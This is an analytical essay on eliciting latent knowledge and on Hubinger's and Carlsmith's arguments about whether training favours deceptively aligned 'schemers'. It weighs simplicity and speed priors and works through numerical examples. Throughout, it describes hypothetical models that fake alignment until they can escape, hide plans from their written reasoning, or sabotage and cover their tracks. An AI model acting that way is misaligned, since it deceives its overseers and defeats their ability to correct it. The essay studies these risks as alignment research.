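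A dishonest reporter could learn to remove the pattern, but it would have to know where human expectations go wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find out would be slow. The reporter might instead use an intermediate model only twice the size of the human one, which would need very little computation compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues say that their case against consistency checks is far from conclusive, and some check might still let an honest reporter use far fewer steps than a dishonest one.

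### Whether the knowledge is already paid for

The translator is appealing because the predictor has already learned where the diamond is, so reporting its location seems to require little more. Whether that is true depends on whether we measure simplicity, speed or volume.

A translator that looks for the diamond at every point in space might be a loop of a few lines, but with 10¹³ points to check, it takes around 10¹³ steps. The instructions for reading the model's knowledge are short, but following them takes a lot of computation. With the Game of Life patterns, the instructions themselves may be long.

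If "free" means few extra bits, the relevant measure is conditional description length, the number of bits needed to specify the reporter given the predictor. One of the report's proposals comes close to measuring this by penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. A translator depends on exactly how its predictor represents the world and outputs gibberish if that representation changes, whereas a simulator needs only the footage and the actions. Because the translator contains so much detail about the predictor, its parameters could also help specify the predictor.

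Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, the simulator 300 and the translator 500. Described separately, the predictor and simulator take 1,300 bits, and the predictor and translator take 1,500. If 250 of the translator's bits also help to describe the predictor, the second total falls to 1,250, so the translator adds fewer bits than the simulator. But the overlap can't be larger than the predictor. If the predictor took only 100 bits, the translator would still add at least 400, while the simulator would add 300.

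Christiano and colleagues reach the same limit through a counterexample. A human simulator could memorise what its predictor looks like, check for it, and give nonsense answers if it finds a different one. It would then work with only one predictor, as the penalty requires. Memorising the predictor takes few bits if the predictor has a short description. Even an enormous predictor can have one if it simulates physics, which applies the same few laws to every atom. They acknowledge that a good predictor also has to specify how the world starts out, including the people in it, and that this takes many bits. They doubt that this makes the proposal work but don't consider the matter settled.

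To predict a world with humans in it, the predictor needs a good model of how humans think, and the simulator can use that model instead of containing its own. Christiano and colleagues think such sharing is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together. The simulator then needs only enough extra bits to locate the model of human judgement and feed it the footage. The translator needs enough to locate the diamond and any other concepts the questions involve. The predictor's existing knowledge therefore makes both reporters simpler, and is not by itself a reason to expect the honest one. (Carlsmith's question of how much complexity it takes to point a goal at a learned concept is closely related.) "Eliciting latent knowledge" sets this case aside because a simulator that builds its own model of humans can already be simpler than the translator.

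None of the report's proposals measures parameter-space volume. The penalty on reporters that work with many predictors counts the predictors that suit a given reporter, not the weight settings that produce it. A penalty on squared weights doesn't measure volume either. To show that translators fill a large share of the reporter's parameter space, someone would have to hold the predictor fixed and estimate what share of the reporter's possible weights translate and what share simulate a human. Showing that the translator has a short description wouldn't be enough, because the Levin-style bound gives only an upper limit on volume.

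### Starting with a simple predictor

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for new proposals and received 197. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one in which the trainers would build a series of predictors, each slightly more complicated than the last, with a reporter for each. They would penalize only the difference between one reporter and the next. If the first predictor were simple enough, the translator might be the reporter with the smallest penalty. After that, adjusting a translator to a slightly different predictor might always incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a simulator.

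For example, if each adjustment takes 20 bits and a switch to simulation takes 300, training keeps the translator at every step, even if it has grown by 1,000 bits after fifty steps. A penalty on total length could favor the simulator well before then. The Alignment Research Center connects the proposal with a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because this takes only small updates. This is a claim about the training path, and it could be true even if the final translator is far from the shortest reporter.

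The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of predicting the world, such as tracking moving objects instead of cells. The new method might have very little influence on the predictions at first, but translating it would still require a whole new dictionary of, say, 500 bits. Adding a human simulator would take fewer bits. The result could be a reporter that translates when the predictor uses the old method and simulates a human when it uses the new one. How serious this is depends on whether real networks acquire new methods in such jumps, which the contest could not settle.

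### Experiments with competing features

Researchers can study a version of this choice by using questions they can check and hiding the answers from the training method. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, could still usually recover the correct answer, especially from the middle layers, so a translator for these questions can be small and fast. A harder test is whether training would find that translator if another feature of the activations fitted equally well.

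Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, set up that competition. They tested prompting methods and linear probes without correct labels for the task, although some probes had labels for an easier one. In one experiment, the methods had to identify correct solutions to school maths problems, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another experiment, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. All except ensembles of one kind of probe gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

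Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most salient in the model. One method, for example, picks the direction along which the model's activations differ most between "yes" and "no" versions of a statement. For the linear probes, salience can't mean fewer weights or fewer steps, because probes that read the same layer have the same number of weights and do the same arithmetic whether they track truth or politics. Salience is a further measure of how easily a method finds a feature, and a network can contain knowledge that scores poorly on it.

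*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its method used no human labels and matched or exceeded human supervision on a range of tasks. Canavan and colleagues respond to such results by arguing that the usual test datasets often contain no feature more salient than truth.

A second group of experiments concerns weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than its teacher. A model that simulated the teacher would have copied its mistakes. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the usual assumption is that the strong model already represents the task well and the weak labels only need to elicit what it knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a theory along these lines for small neural networks. But *An Active-Bottleneck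 Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that the effect can occur without latent knowledge, in linear regression where the student and teacher choose from the same class of functions, and that the number of examples the teacher labels is enough to cause it. A student that outperforms its teacher therefore may not be reporting latent knowledge.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites weak-to-strong results to support the hope that the intended behaviour is the simplest fit to human feedback. It also cites evidence that networks learn simpler functions earlier in training (an argument about the training path) and that simple functions take up more of parameter space (an argument about volume). Neither of these two kinds of evidence measures how much complexity or computation a language model needs to answer honestly.

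Their own experiment creates a near tie between honesty and constant agreement. A language model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the imagined evaluator was. If those values are evenly spread, both strategies earn the same on average. The model's rate of wrongly accepting answers was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after training without any information about the evaluator. The model certainly had the capacity to add single digits, but with nothing in the reward to favour honesty, that rate barely changed.

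Harris and colleagues then added a label to each prompt that gave the evaluator's suggestibility, so the model could now earn more reward by being honest with strict evaluators and agreeable with suggestible ones. When they used a label for a stricter evaluator than any in training, the rate fell to 21.6% on average, although the model kept agreeing in three of the nine training runs. The improvement came from a change in which behaviour the reward favoured, so it isn't evidence that honesty was simple or quick to compute.

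One-digit sums also can't distinguish a translator from a simulator of a perfectly strict human, since both answer them correctly. The Alignment Research Center had raised this problem about contest entries that label the training data by the evaluator's quality. A reporter might learn how people at each quality level answer, then behave badly when asked to answer at a level that no real person could have reached.

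## Hubinger's argument from counts, bits and the simplest objective

Christiano and colleagues asked whether a network that knows where the diamond is will report it honestly. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (August 2022), Hubinger similarly asks whether a network that knows what its trainers want will adopt that as its own goal or become a schemer. His best guess is that gradient descent will produce schemers by default. He gives two separate arguments, one about the path that training takes and one about the finished model. In the second, he changes the measure of simplicity more than once.

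### Three models that understand the goal

Hubinger assumes that trainers keep finding a model's mistakes and adding situations that expose them, until a model can score well only if it fully understands what they want. For example, researchers once trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin corrects that mistake. Hubinger then compares three types of model that would all score perfectly.

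An internally aligned model has the trainers' goal written out in full as its objective. A corrigibly aligned model's objective is to find out what the trainers want and do it. This objective is a pointer, a short specification that picks out a concept already in the model's world model. A deceptively aligned model is a schemer, which uses its world model to work out what will satisfy the trainers. The first two are intended-goal models.

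Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, but he follows it to the letter because he is afraid of hell.

A pointer can also pick out the wrong thing and keep doing so after the model learns more. Hubinger gives the example of a duckling whose goal is to follow the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother. If a human raised it, it will follow the human and keep following them even if it later learns which duck is its mother.

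The three types come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Hubinger co-wrote. They differ in how information about the training goal gets into the model. In one, training builds the information into the model's objective. In the other two, the model learns it as a fact about the world, and either the objective points to that fact or the model uses the fact only as a means to some other end.

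Hubinger argues that which type emerges depends on path dependence, or how much the result of training depends on what the model happens to learn early on. If path dependence is high, two nearly identical training runs can produce very different models. His evidence for high path dependence is an experiment in which copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes performed very differently on new tasks. If path dependence is low, similar runs converge on the same solution. His evidence for low path dependence includes research that found a fairly close match between how often gradient descent finds a function and how often random draws of the weights do. He also cites "grokking", in which a network that does badly on new arithmetic problems for a long time eventually learns the exact algorithm. An audience member pointed out that the grokking in his example stops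 if the trainers remove weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both possible.

Not every measure of a model's simplicity or speed is relevant in both scenarios. According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a follow-up post from September 2022, if path dependence is as high as it can be, nobody can use the simplicity or depth of the finished circuits to predict which of two models will emerge. Predicting that requires tracing the order in which the network learns things.

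### A short path to a schemer

In the high path dependence scenario, a model first learns proxies, rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as an unreliable coin detector. Gradient descent then improves the proxies and the world model together, with diminishing returns to both. To become internally aligned, the model would need perfect proxies before it learned that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely for a complicated goal. A model with a rough proxy already gets most of the reward, so refining the proxy adds little, while on difficult tasks a better understanding of the world keeps increasing the reward.

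At some point, then, the world model represents what the trainers want more accurately than the proxies do. Hubinger calls this difference an overhang. Suppose the detector mistakes some yellow buttons for coins, although the world model contains the information that the trainers don't want buttons. The model would get more reward if it used this information to choose its actions, and two changes would make it do so.

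Gradient descent could replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's understanding of the training goal, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. This pointer is hard to get exactly right. "Whatever this person says", "whatever the person in that chair says" and "whatever the head of the company says" usually pick out the same instructions, but a sufficiently varied training process will include cases where they differ. A wrong pointer loses some reward in those cases, so gradient descent has to keep adjusting it, for smaller and smaller gains.

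Alternatively, gradient descent could keep the proxies and make them long-term. A model whose goal was to get gold coins in the current episode (one run of the task) would now aim to get them forever. Because it understands training, it would realise that it can get more coins in the long run by doing what the trainers want until it is free to do otherwise. The faulty detector would no longer reduce its reward. The model would immediately act on anything new it learned about the trainers' wishes, whereas the duckling keeps following the human. Hubinger calls this change "really short and simple" and thinks this path is the most likely of the three.

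"Short" and "simple" here describe the change, not the resulting model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the messy proxies take 50,000 bits to describe, making them long-term takes another 10, and a correct pointer takes 300. The schemer's goal is 50,010 bits long and the corrigibly aligned model's is 300. Gradient descent might still produce the schemer, because it gets there in one small change that immediately improves performance. Hubinger judges this scenario by how many changes a path requires and how much each one improves performance, and he explicitly sets simplicity and speed aside. Carlsmith also separates arguments about the path from direct comparisons of finished models. So even if Hubinger is right about the path, that doesn't support the claim that schemers have shorter descriptions.

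The two scenarios also predict different schemers. Once a model is scheming, it earns the same reward whatever it ultimately wants, so reward stops shaping its goal. Hubinger describes the proxies as having "crystallized", apart from any changes due to regularization, so the schemer wants something left over from early training, such as gold coins. Carlsmith points out that if training reliably finds the simplest goal, we should instead expect a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, which might be maximising hydrogen even if hydrogen had never mattered in training. He is sceptical of such predictions.

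Carlsmith also notes a tension between crystallised goals and a strong preference for simple ones. A model that expects training to keep simplifying its goal has less reason to scheme, because scheming won't preserve the goal. Hubinger replied that the model might cooperate anyway, in case it is the model that training favours. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would believe this if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest. He seems to be right, and if so, the same prediction can't rely on both crystallisation to explain why the goal survives and simplicity to explain why training selected it.

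Robert Kirk, in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, doubts that making a goal long-term is a small change. The model needs to be able to plan that far ahead, and some proxies are tied to the length of the task. It isn't obvious, for example, what the long-term version of "start wrapping up so that the human can see the result" would be. Kirk also questions the overhang, the store of unused knowledge about the training goal that a schemer would exploit. If the model's concept of that goal improves because it is useful to aim at, then the model is presumably already aiming at it, leaving no unused knowledge to exploit. These objections are about the path training takes, and so is the evidence that could settle them. Hubinger says that researchers have found coin detectors inside game-playing networks, but that nobody could yet reliably extract a model's proxies or world model.

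### Weights and activations

A member of Hubinger's audience asked whether a schemer must be more complex than an aligned model, since it has its own goal and also has to model the training process. Hubinger answered that it needs more computation but is no more complex. A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations are temporary numbers it computes from each input. A schemer can work out on each run that "follow your mother" is what the trainers want, so this conclusion exists only in its activations and doesn't need to be stored in its weights. The prime-factor search also saves space by doing more work on each run.

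A model can save bits by leaving out conclusions it can work out, but it still needs the information to work them out from. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, some of this information comes from the environment. Suppose the trainers' wishes fill a 10,000-bit document that the model can read whenever it runs. An internally aligned model would carry a copy, while a schemer could carry a short instruction to read the document and save almost 10,000 bits. A corrigibly aligned model could do the same. The 2019 paper accordingly says that both types have shorter descriptions than an internally aligned model but may need more computation. The saving is therefore a reason to expect less internal alignment, but not to expect schemers instead of corrigibly aligned models.

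In the 2022 talk, all three models have essentially the same complete world model, so an internally aligned model contains the trainers' goal twice, once as knowledge and once as its objective. The shortest program that gave the same answers would not repeat the goal, so the second copy adds to the description length only if the description must reproduce the procedure the model actually follows. This is the stricter of the two readings of "does what the network does".

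### From code length to the simplest objective

In the low path dependence scenario, Hubinger looks only at properties of the finished model. He considers two, simplicity and speed, and concedes that training has other biases that researchers understand less well. (He thinks that speed favours the aligned models, but that a training process that selected for it would produce models that generalise badly.)

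Hubinger first defines simplicity as description length, the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm. He also describes it in terms of how complex the algorithm is to specify in the weights, which is closer to what Carlsmith calls parameter simplicity. Carlsmith remarks that Hubinger does not clearly distinguish the two.

A little later, Hubinger described simplicity as how precisely one has to aim to hit a model in the space of all possible models. If that space consists of weight settings and one draws them at random, this amounts to parameter-space volume. When an audience member asked which space he meant, Hubinger said that he usually means either weight settings or functions, and that the two are pretty close. They are not close for counting, because very many weight settings can compute the same function.

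Hubinger then estimates simplicity, "as a first pass", by counting the models in each class. There is essentially one internally aligned model, because there is only one way to want exactly what the trainers want. There are several corrigibly aligned models, since different pointers can lead to the same place, as Luther could use any of several identical Bibles. There are a huge number of schemers, because a schemer can have any long-term goal. Hubinger infers that schemers probably take fewer bits to specify. Charlie Steiner objects in the comments that "exactly what the trainers want" has more than one version if the AI has to decide cases too difficult for the trainers, although he agrees that there are still far fewer versions than schemers.

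The count measures how many bits it takes to narrow the possible models down to a class, which is different from the length of any model in that class. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible models, of which 2⁹⁰ are schemers and one is internally aligned. Narrowing the possibilities down to the schemers takes 10 bits. But if every model has a 100-bit label, specifying a particular schemer takes 100 bits, the same as specifying the internally aligned model. The count therefore shows that schemers are numerous, but not that any of them is simple. Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a set of goals with the simplicity of a goal in the set.

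Hubinger's "slightly more concrete" version of the argument replaces the count with the simplest member of each class. He divides a model into a world model, an optimization procedure that finds ways to achieve goals, and an objective for that procedure to pursue:

description length of the model ≈ world model + optimization procedure + objective

All three types need to understand the world and plan well, so Hubinger takes the first two terms to be the same for each, and only the objective differs. The internally aligned model has to specify the whole training goal, and the corrigibly aligned model has to specify the simplest pointer that always leads to it. The schemer needs only the simplest goal that extends over the long term, such as paperclips or stamps.

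For example, the world model might take a million bits and the optimization procedure 10,000. The objective might then take 5,000 bits for the internally aligned model, 300 for the corrigibly aligned one and 50 for the schemer. If the trainers' goal became twice as complicated, the internally aligned model's objective would take 10,000 bits. On Hubinger's account, the corrigibly aligned model's would also take more, while the schemer's would still take 50. He concludes that the more complicated the training goal, the greater the schemer's advantage.

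Hubinger switches to the simplest member because, under a simplicity prior, it approximates the whole class well. Carlsmith interprets this as assuming that training selects models with a probability proportional to their simplicity, and he doesn't take that for granted. Even with such a prior, a large class might contain no short programs, so counting a class's members and looking at its simplest member can lead to different answers.

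*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* connects the number of objectives to their simplicity more carefully. It argues that misaligned objectives outnumber aligned ones, so there are more chances for at least one misaligned objective to be especially simple. This is reasonable if description lengths are distributed similarly in the two groups, since the shortest of a million goals will probably be shorter than the shortest of ten. But it doesn't hold if the trainers' goal is itself very simple.

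*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a potentially important case, language models trained only to predict text. Hubinger and colleagues measure a goal's simplicity by its description complexity given a good world model, which is a conditional description length. Nearly all of the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, so they think that once a network has a world model, the goal of predicting well takes about as few bits as the simplest long-term goal. They expect a goal like satisfying human preferences to take many more. However, the model also has to represent where its data come from, and they worry that some safe ways of doing this take more bits than a schemer's goal.

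Hubinger and colleagues say that schemers have the advantage over corrigibly aligned models only if a pointer to the true goal takes many more bits than a very simple long-term goal. In the example above, this difference between the schemer and the corrigibly aligned model is 250 bits. The 4,950-bit difference between the schemer and the internally aligned model does not affect this condition.

### What the subtraction assumes

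Cancelling the world models creates a serious problem for Hubinger's argument. Kirk points out that a schemer has to plan to satisfy the training goal, so it must contain a pointer to that goal. If the pointer is part of the world model, and all the world models are the same, then the aligned model has the pointer too and can use it as its objective with very little added length. If the aligned model's world model lacks the pointer, then the schemer's world model is longer and the two do not cancel. In the example, both the schemer and the corrigibly aligned model would need the 300-bit pointer. Kirk expects the simplest objectives of the two types to be about equally long. Assuming identical world models therefore makes the comparison easier but also removes most of the difference in length between the models.

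The division into three parts is an idealisation. Hubinger doesn't necessarily expect real models to look like this, and says that his clean story, in which training ends with exactly one of the three types, is almost certainly false. He defends such simplifications in a December 2022 post, *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, where he writes that networks are probably doing something stranger than explicit search, but that "something stranger" predicts almost nothing. That is a good reason to use a simplified model, but the size of the gap still depends on the simplification. If the circuits that represent a network's goals also handle its perception and planning, there is no separate objective to measure, and we would have to compare the lengths of the two whole networks. If the networks are a million bits long, a one per cent error in either length is 10,000 bits, 40 times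 the difference we are looking for.

Carlsmith also raises an objection about the optimization procedure. Unlike an intended-goal model, a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to turn on its trainers. Hubinger counts this reasoning as extra running time, but Carlsmith thinks it could also require extra code or parameters, especially if the model's goals and planning are not neatly separated.

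That depends on how general the planner is. A chess program needs no special code for sacrificing its queen, because its ordinary search will find the sacrifice when it is the best move. A planner that could pursue any goal over any length of time might find "cooperate for now" in the same way, and Hubinger says that a schemer would use instrumental reasoning that the model already has. But a network that had only needed to plan a few minutes ahead might need new machinery to plan for years. If that machinery took more than 250 bits in the example, the corrigibly aligned model would be the shorter of the two. Carlsmith raises this possibility but gives no estimate, so the objection weakens the case for schemers without reversing it.

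### Ten bits or 10,000

Near the end of *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger says that developers are "some number of bits underwater", meaning that training favours schemers by some margin and developers have to apply at least that much pressure in the other direction. If the margin is 10 bits, he thinks a modest change such as ensembling (combining several models) might be enough. If it is 10,000 bits, developers may have to fundamentally redesign how they train models. He considers it unclear which figure is closer to the truth. When a commenter asked about doubling or quadrupling the pressure, he replied that this would amount to only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were so small in either direction.

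If each bit halves the odds, a 10-bit gap means 1,024 schemers for every intended-goal model. A developer with a perfect test for scheming could expect to find an intended-goal model after about a thousand training runs. With a gap of 10,000 bits, the ratio would have more than 3,000 digits, and no feasible number of runs would be enough.

These are bits of probability, which correspond to the relative sizes of two regions of model space on the slide Hubinger was describing. Comparing the objectives, however, gives a difference in bits of code. The two are equal only if each bit added to a model's description halves its probability under training, and neither the Levin-style bound nor Bushnaq's results establish this for neural networks. If the factor per bit is smaller than 2, the advantage shrinks, as it does with restricted padding. At a factor of 1.01, a schemer whose description is 250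 bits shorter is only about 12 times as likely as its rival, which is less than 4 bits of probability. If path dependence is high, the lengths of the finished programs don't determine the odds at all.

Hubinger guesses that developers would gain about two bits by making a model write out its reasoning and penalising any deception they see there. This would eliminate schemers whose plans are visible in the text, but the next simplest schemer would keep its plans out of the text, and he doubts that it would be much more complex. A gain of two bits would help only if the gap were already very small.

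In the comments, Hubinger put the chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and at about 70% if they keep scaling up language modelling. He asked readers not to take these figures too seriously, and he did not derive them from an estimate of the gap in bits.

A later commenter argues that the analysis needs updating to account for written reasoning and for how developers now build models. Developers first train a network on human text, which gives it a distorted version of human tendencies, and then modify it with further training. Counting every long-term goal as equally available leaves out this starting point, and so does looking only for the shortest goal.

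## The objection that scheming is slow

Hubinger compares objectives by counting bits and ignores running time. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he concedes that schemers do worse on running time. A model that wants what its trainers want can start on the task at once, while a schemer must first work out, on every run, that serving their goal serves its own.

Carlsmith points out that besides deciding to play along, a schemer has to keep checking whether it can escape or take over yet. He thinks this could be the harder task if its trainers are setting traps, and compares it to choosing the moment for a coup in a surveillance state where the police control much of what you see. A schemer that sabotages its trainers' work also has to cover its tracks, which can mean inventing a false account and keeping the details consistent, when an honest model could just report what happened. But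 sabotage is optional, and a schemer that avoids it can act like any other high-scoring model until an obvious opportunity comes.

This extra work makes schemers less likely only if training favours models that compute less. *Deception I ain't got time for that* (July 2022) suggests modifying training to favour such models. The term "speed prior" goes back to *The Speed Prior* (2002) by Schmidhuber, who was dissatisfied that the standard simplicity prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

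### Three programs and an exchange rate

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (April 2022) develops the objection in the most detail. It grew out of conversations with Hubinger, who disagrees with its conclusion. It compares three programs.

The fast honest program stores a procedure for finding the goal of the current task and pursues that goal. The simple deceptive program stores only the simplest possible goal and an instruction to plan for the task and the outside world together. Its planner has to work out the rest, including what the trainers want. The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a test for whether it has left training. For example, it might look for the factors of a number too large for its trainers to have factored to trick it.

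Let c be a component's description length in bits and t the number of steps it takes. All three programs contain the same planner and background knowledge, and all three plan for the current task, so those terms cancel. This leaves:

| Program | Description length | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | c(goal reader) | t(goal reader) |
| Simple deceptive | c(simplest goal) + c(combine) | t(combine) + t(find trainers' goal) + t(plan for outside world) |
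| Fast deceptive | c(goal reader) + c(simplest goal) + c(deployment test) | t(goal reader) + t(deployment test) |

The fast deceptive program contains everything in the honest one and more, so it loses on both measures. The simple deceptive program is slower than the honest one, but it is shorter if the goal reader takes more bits than the simplest goal and the combining instruction put together. Choosing between them requires an exchange rate g, the number of steps that training treats as equivalent to one bit. If g is constant, the simple deceptive program wins when

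g × (bits it saves) > extra steps it takes.

(The post prints a shortened form of this condition with the inequality the wrong way round, but its discussion fits the version given here.)

Suppose the goal reader takes 300 bits and 10 steps, the simplest goal 50 bits, and the combining instruction 20 bits and 10 steps. Finding the trainers' goal takes 400 steps, planning for the outside world 600, and planning for the task itself 10,000. The deployment test takes 30 bits and 20 steps. Leaving out the shared bits, the honest program then has 300 bits and takes 10,010 steps, the simple deceptive program has 70 bits and takes 11,010 steps, and the fast deceptive program has 380 bits and takes 10,030 steps. The simple deceptive program is 230 bits shorter than the honest one but takes 1,000 more steps, so the two break even when a bit is worth about 4.3 steps. The honest program wins by the equivalent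 of 540 steps if a bit is worth two steps, and the simple deceptive program wins by 1,300 if a bit is worth ten.

The standard speed prior, which divides a program's weight by its number of steps, penalizes the schemer's extra steps far less than a constant rate of two steps per bit does. Going from 10,010 steps to 11,010 reduces the weight by about 9%, or 0.14 bits, while the schemer saves 230 bits. This prior would favor the honest program only if the schemer took more than about 2²³⁰ times as many steps. The anti-deceptive conclusion therefore needs a much harsher penalty on time.

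The post predicts a favourable exchange rate because a search has to consider several candidates before it finds a fact, so finding the fact again on every run should take more resources than storing it. It cites chess programs, where a few years of better heuristics are worth an exponential increase in computing power. The post calls this intuition vague. The argument shows that deriving a fact takes more steps than looking it up, but it doesn't establish how many steps a bit is worth.

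The comparison also leaves out Hubinger's corrigibly aligned model, which can save bits in the same way as the schemer. Suppose the corrigible model's objective takes 90 bits. It would need 10,400 steps, so the schemer would be only 20 bits shorter and still 610 steps slower. The schemer would then win only if a bit were worth more than about 30 steps. Including this honest program changes the break-even point by a factor of seven in this example.

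Hubinger raises a different difficulty in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, an earlier post. If a model has memory, it can work out what the trainers want once and look up the answer afterwards. The schemer's extra thousand steps, spread over a thousand runs, come to about one step per run. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* accepts this point and recommends that developers avoid memory that carries over between episodes. Carlsmith is less sure that memory removes the schemer's disadvantage, because a stored conclusion takes up space much as a stored goal does. He adds that once "do well in training" is stored and producing good behaviour, gradient descent might keep it and discard the goal that led to it, and the model would then no longer be a schemer.

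Hubinger also considers models that search for an algorithm to solve each new problem. The fastest search will tend to return the algorithm that is easiest to find, which is probably a short one. Training could therefore select strictly for speed and still produce a model whose own search favours simplicity. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* uses this argument to rebut the claim that a sharp speed prior would "squeeze out" deceptive thinking. Hubinger admits that a simplicity prior has a similar weakness, since the simplest search procedure need not look for the simplest algorithm. The argument therefore counts against guarantees based on either speed or simplicity, and gives no particular reason to expect schemers.

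### The smallest network that fits

Hubinger's main reply is that developers would have to avoid selecting for speed because it would produce worse models. His evidence is double descent, a pattern seen when researchers train networks of increasing size on the same data. As the networks get larger, errors on new data fall, then rise to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit all its training data, then fall again.

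*How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses a curve of results from language models that were trained to translate and differ in the size of their internal representation. Hubinger reasons that someone who wanted the fastest model would choose the one with the fewest parameters that still fits the training data. That model does worst on new data of all the models on the curve. He concludes that real-world data follow a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior, and predicts that developers will move away from speed as they look for models that generalise better.

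This argument treats the number of parameters as a measure of speed because, as *Musings on the Speed Prior* explains, larger models need more computation to run. But when Carlsmith estimates how much a schemer gains from a simpler goal, he treats a goal as simpler if it takes fewer parameters to represent. Hubinger comes close to this reading in *Musings*, where he says that the number of gates in a circuit is a type of description length. On this reading, the smallest network that fits is the simplest one, and the curve shows that selecting for simplicity gives the worst generalisation. An experiment that varies only the number of parameters therefore can't show that simplicity generalises better than speed.

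Whether the small network is fast depends on which steps we count. Suppose a layer takes in 512 numbers and puts out 512. It has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights and does one multiplication for each. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights and multiplications to 1,048,576. But if the machine adds pairs of numbers in parallel, the wider layer needs only ten rounds of additions instead of nine. A commenter on Hubinger's post therefore objects that double-descent experiments vary width, which leaves speed largely unchanged.

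Hubinger had already conceded most of this. He notes in the post that networks perform about equally well over a very wide range of width-to-depth ratios, so a heavy penalty on depth seems compatible with good performance. Depth also better matches the schemer's extra work, in which each inference depends on the previous one. The evidence from double descent therefore does not undermine the version of the speed objection that concerns depth.

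The curve shows that picking the narrowest network that can fit the data is a bad idea. It doesn't test a preference for quicker algorithms within a network of fixed size, because such a network does the same number of multiplications whatever its weights compute. Carlsmith also cites an objection from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah that the large models of the time did not fit their training data. "The smallest model that fits" may therefore not describe any choice their developers faced.

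Hubinger said in his talk that he regards double descent as a clue about inductive bias, not as the problem itself. He predicts that double descent would disappear if one could make models available to training from simplest to most complex, because the first model to fit the data would also generalise best. That experiment would be a much better test of his view, provided the experimenters did not use parameter count to measure simplicity.

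He has since argued that larger networks are more biased towards simplicity. A larger network can run algorithms that need more computation, so training can look for the shortest solution among a wider range of them. In the prime factors example, a network that can perform only 500 divisions cannot run the full search and has to rely on something like the table. One that can perform 2,000 could use either, and the search has a far shorter description. But the larger network also has more room for the table, so we still need a separate reason to think training would choose the search. The claim also makes sense only if "simple" refers to description length, because a larger network has more parameters and is therefore less simple by that measure.

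Hubinger's second argument for the claim is that if any learner generalises well exactly to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior, and larger networks generalise better, then larger networks must approximate a simplicity prior more closely. The argument is valid, but its first premise already contains the link between simplicity and generalisation that double descent was supposed to support. It also doesn't rest on any measurement of program length, so it gives no independent reason to expect training to select the shortest goal.

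### Caps, worst cases and averages

An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, which caps its computation but doesn't reward it for finishing early. If an honest model needs 80 layers and a schemer needs 90, a network with 100 could implement either. Hubinger says that speed has traditionally worked more as a hard cap than as a soft bias in machine learning.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes that developers start with a low cap on the computation allowed for each action and raise it gradually until the model performs well. In the example with three programs, a cap of 10,500 steps would admit the honest program and exclude the simple deceptive one. The fast deceptive program would also fit, but a preference for short programs would choose the honest one, which is shorter. At a cap of 12,000 steps, all three would fit, and the same preference would choose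 the simple deceptive program. The method works only if developers stop between 10,010 and 11,010 steps, and they would have to find that range without being able to tell the honest program from the simple deceptive one by its behaviour.

Developers could instead penalise each step, but they would have to choose between penalising the most steps a model takes on any input (its worst case) and the average over many inputs. Suppose a model handles 990 easy inputs in 100 steps each and 10 hard ones in 10,000 each, and that scheming adds 50 steps to an input. If the model schemes on every input, its worst case rises from 10,000 steps to 10,050, or 0.5%, while its average rises from 199 to 249, or 25%. A penalty on the average is therefore much more sensitive to a model that schemes every time. But if the model schemes only on the hard inputs, its average rises by just half a step. Under a worst-case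 penalty, it could scheme on all the easy inputs without increasing the penalty.

Hubinger expects something like this from a preference for models that are fast on average. He thinks such a model would not be deceptive on inputs with a quick solution, but might still be deceptive on inputs that require a lot of complex reasoning. Deception may well matter most on those harder inputs. He also doesn't claim that models selected for average speed would generalise well.

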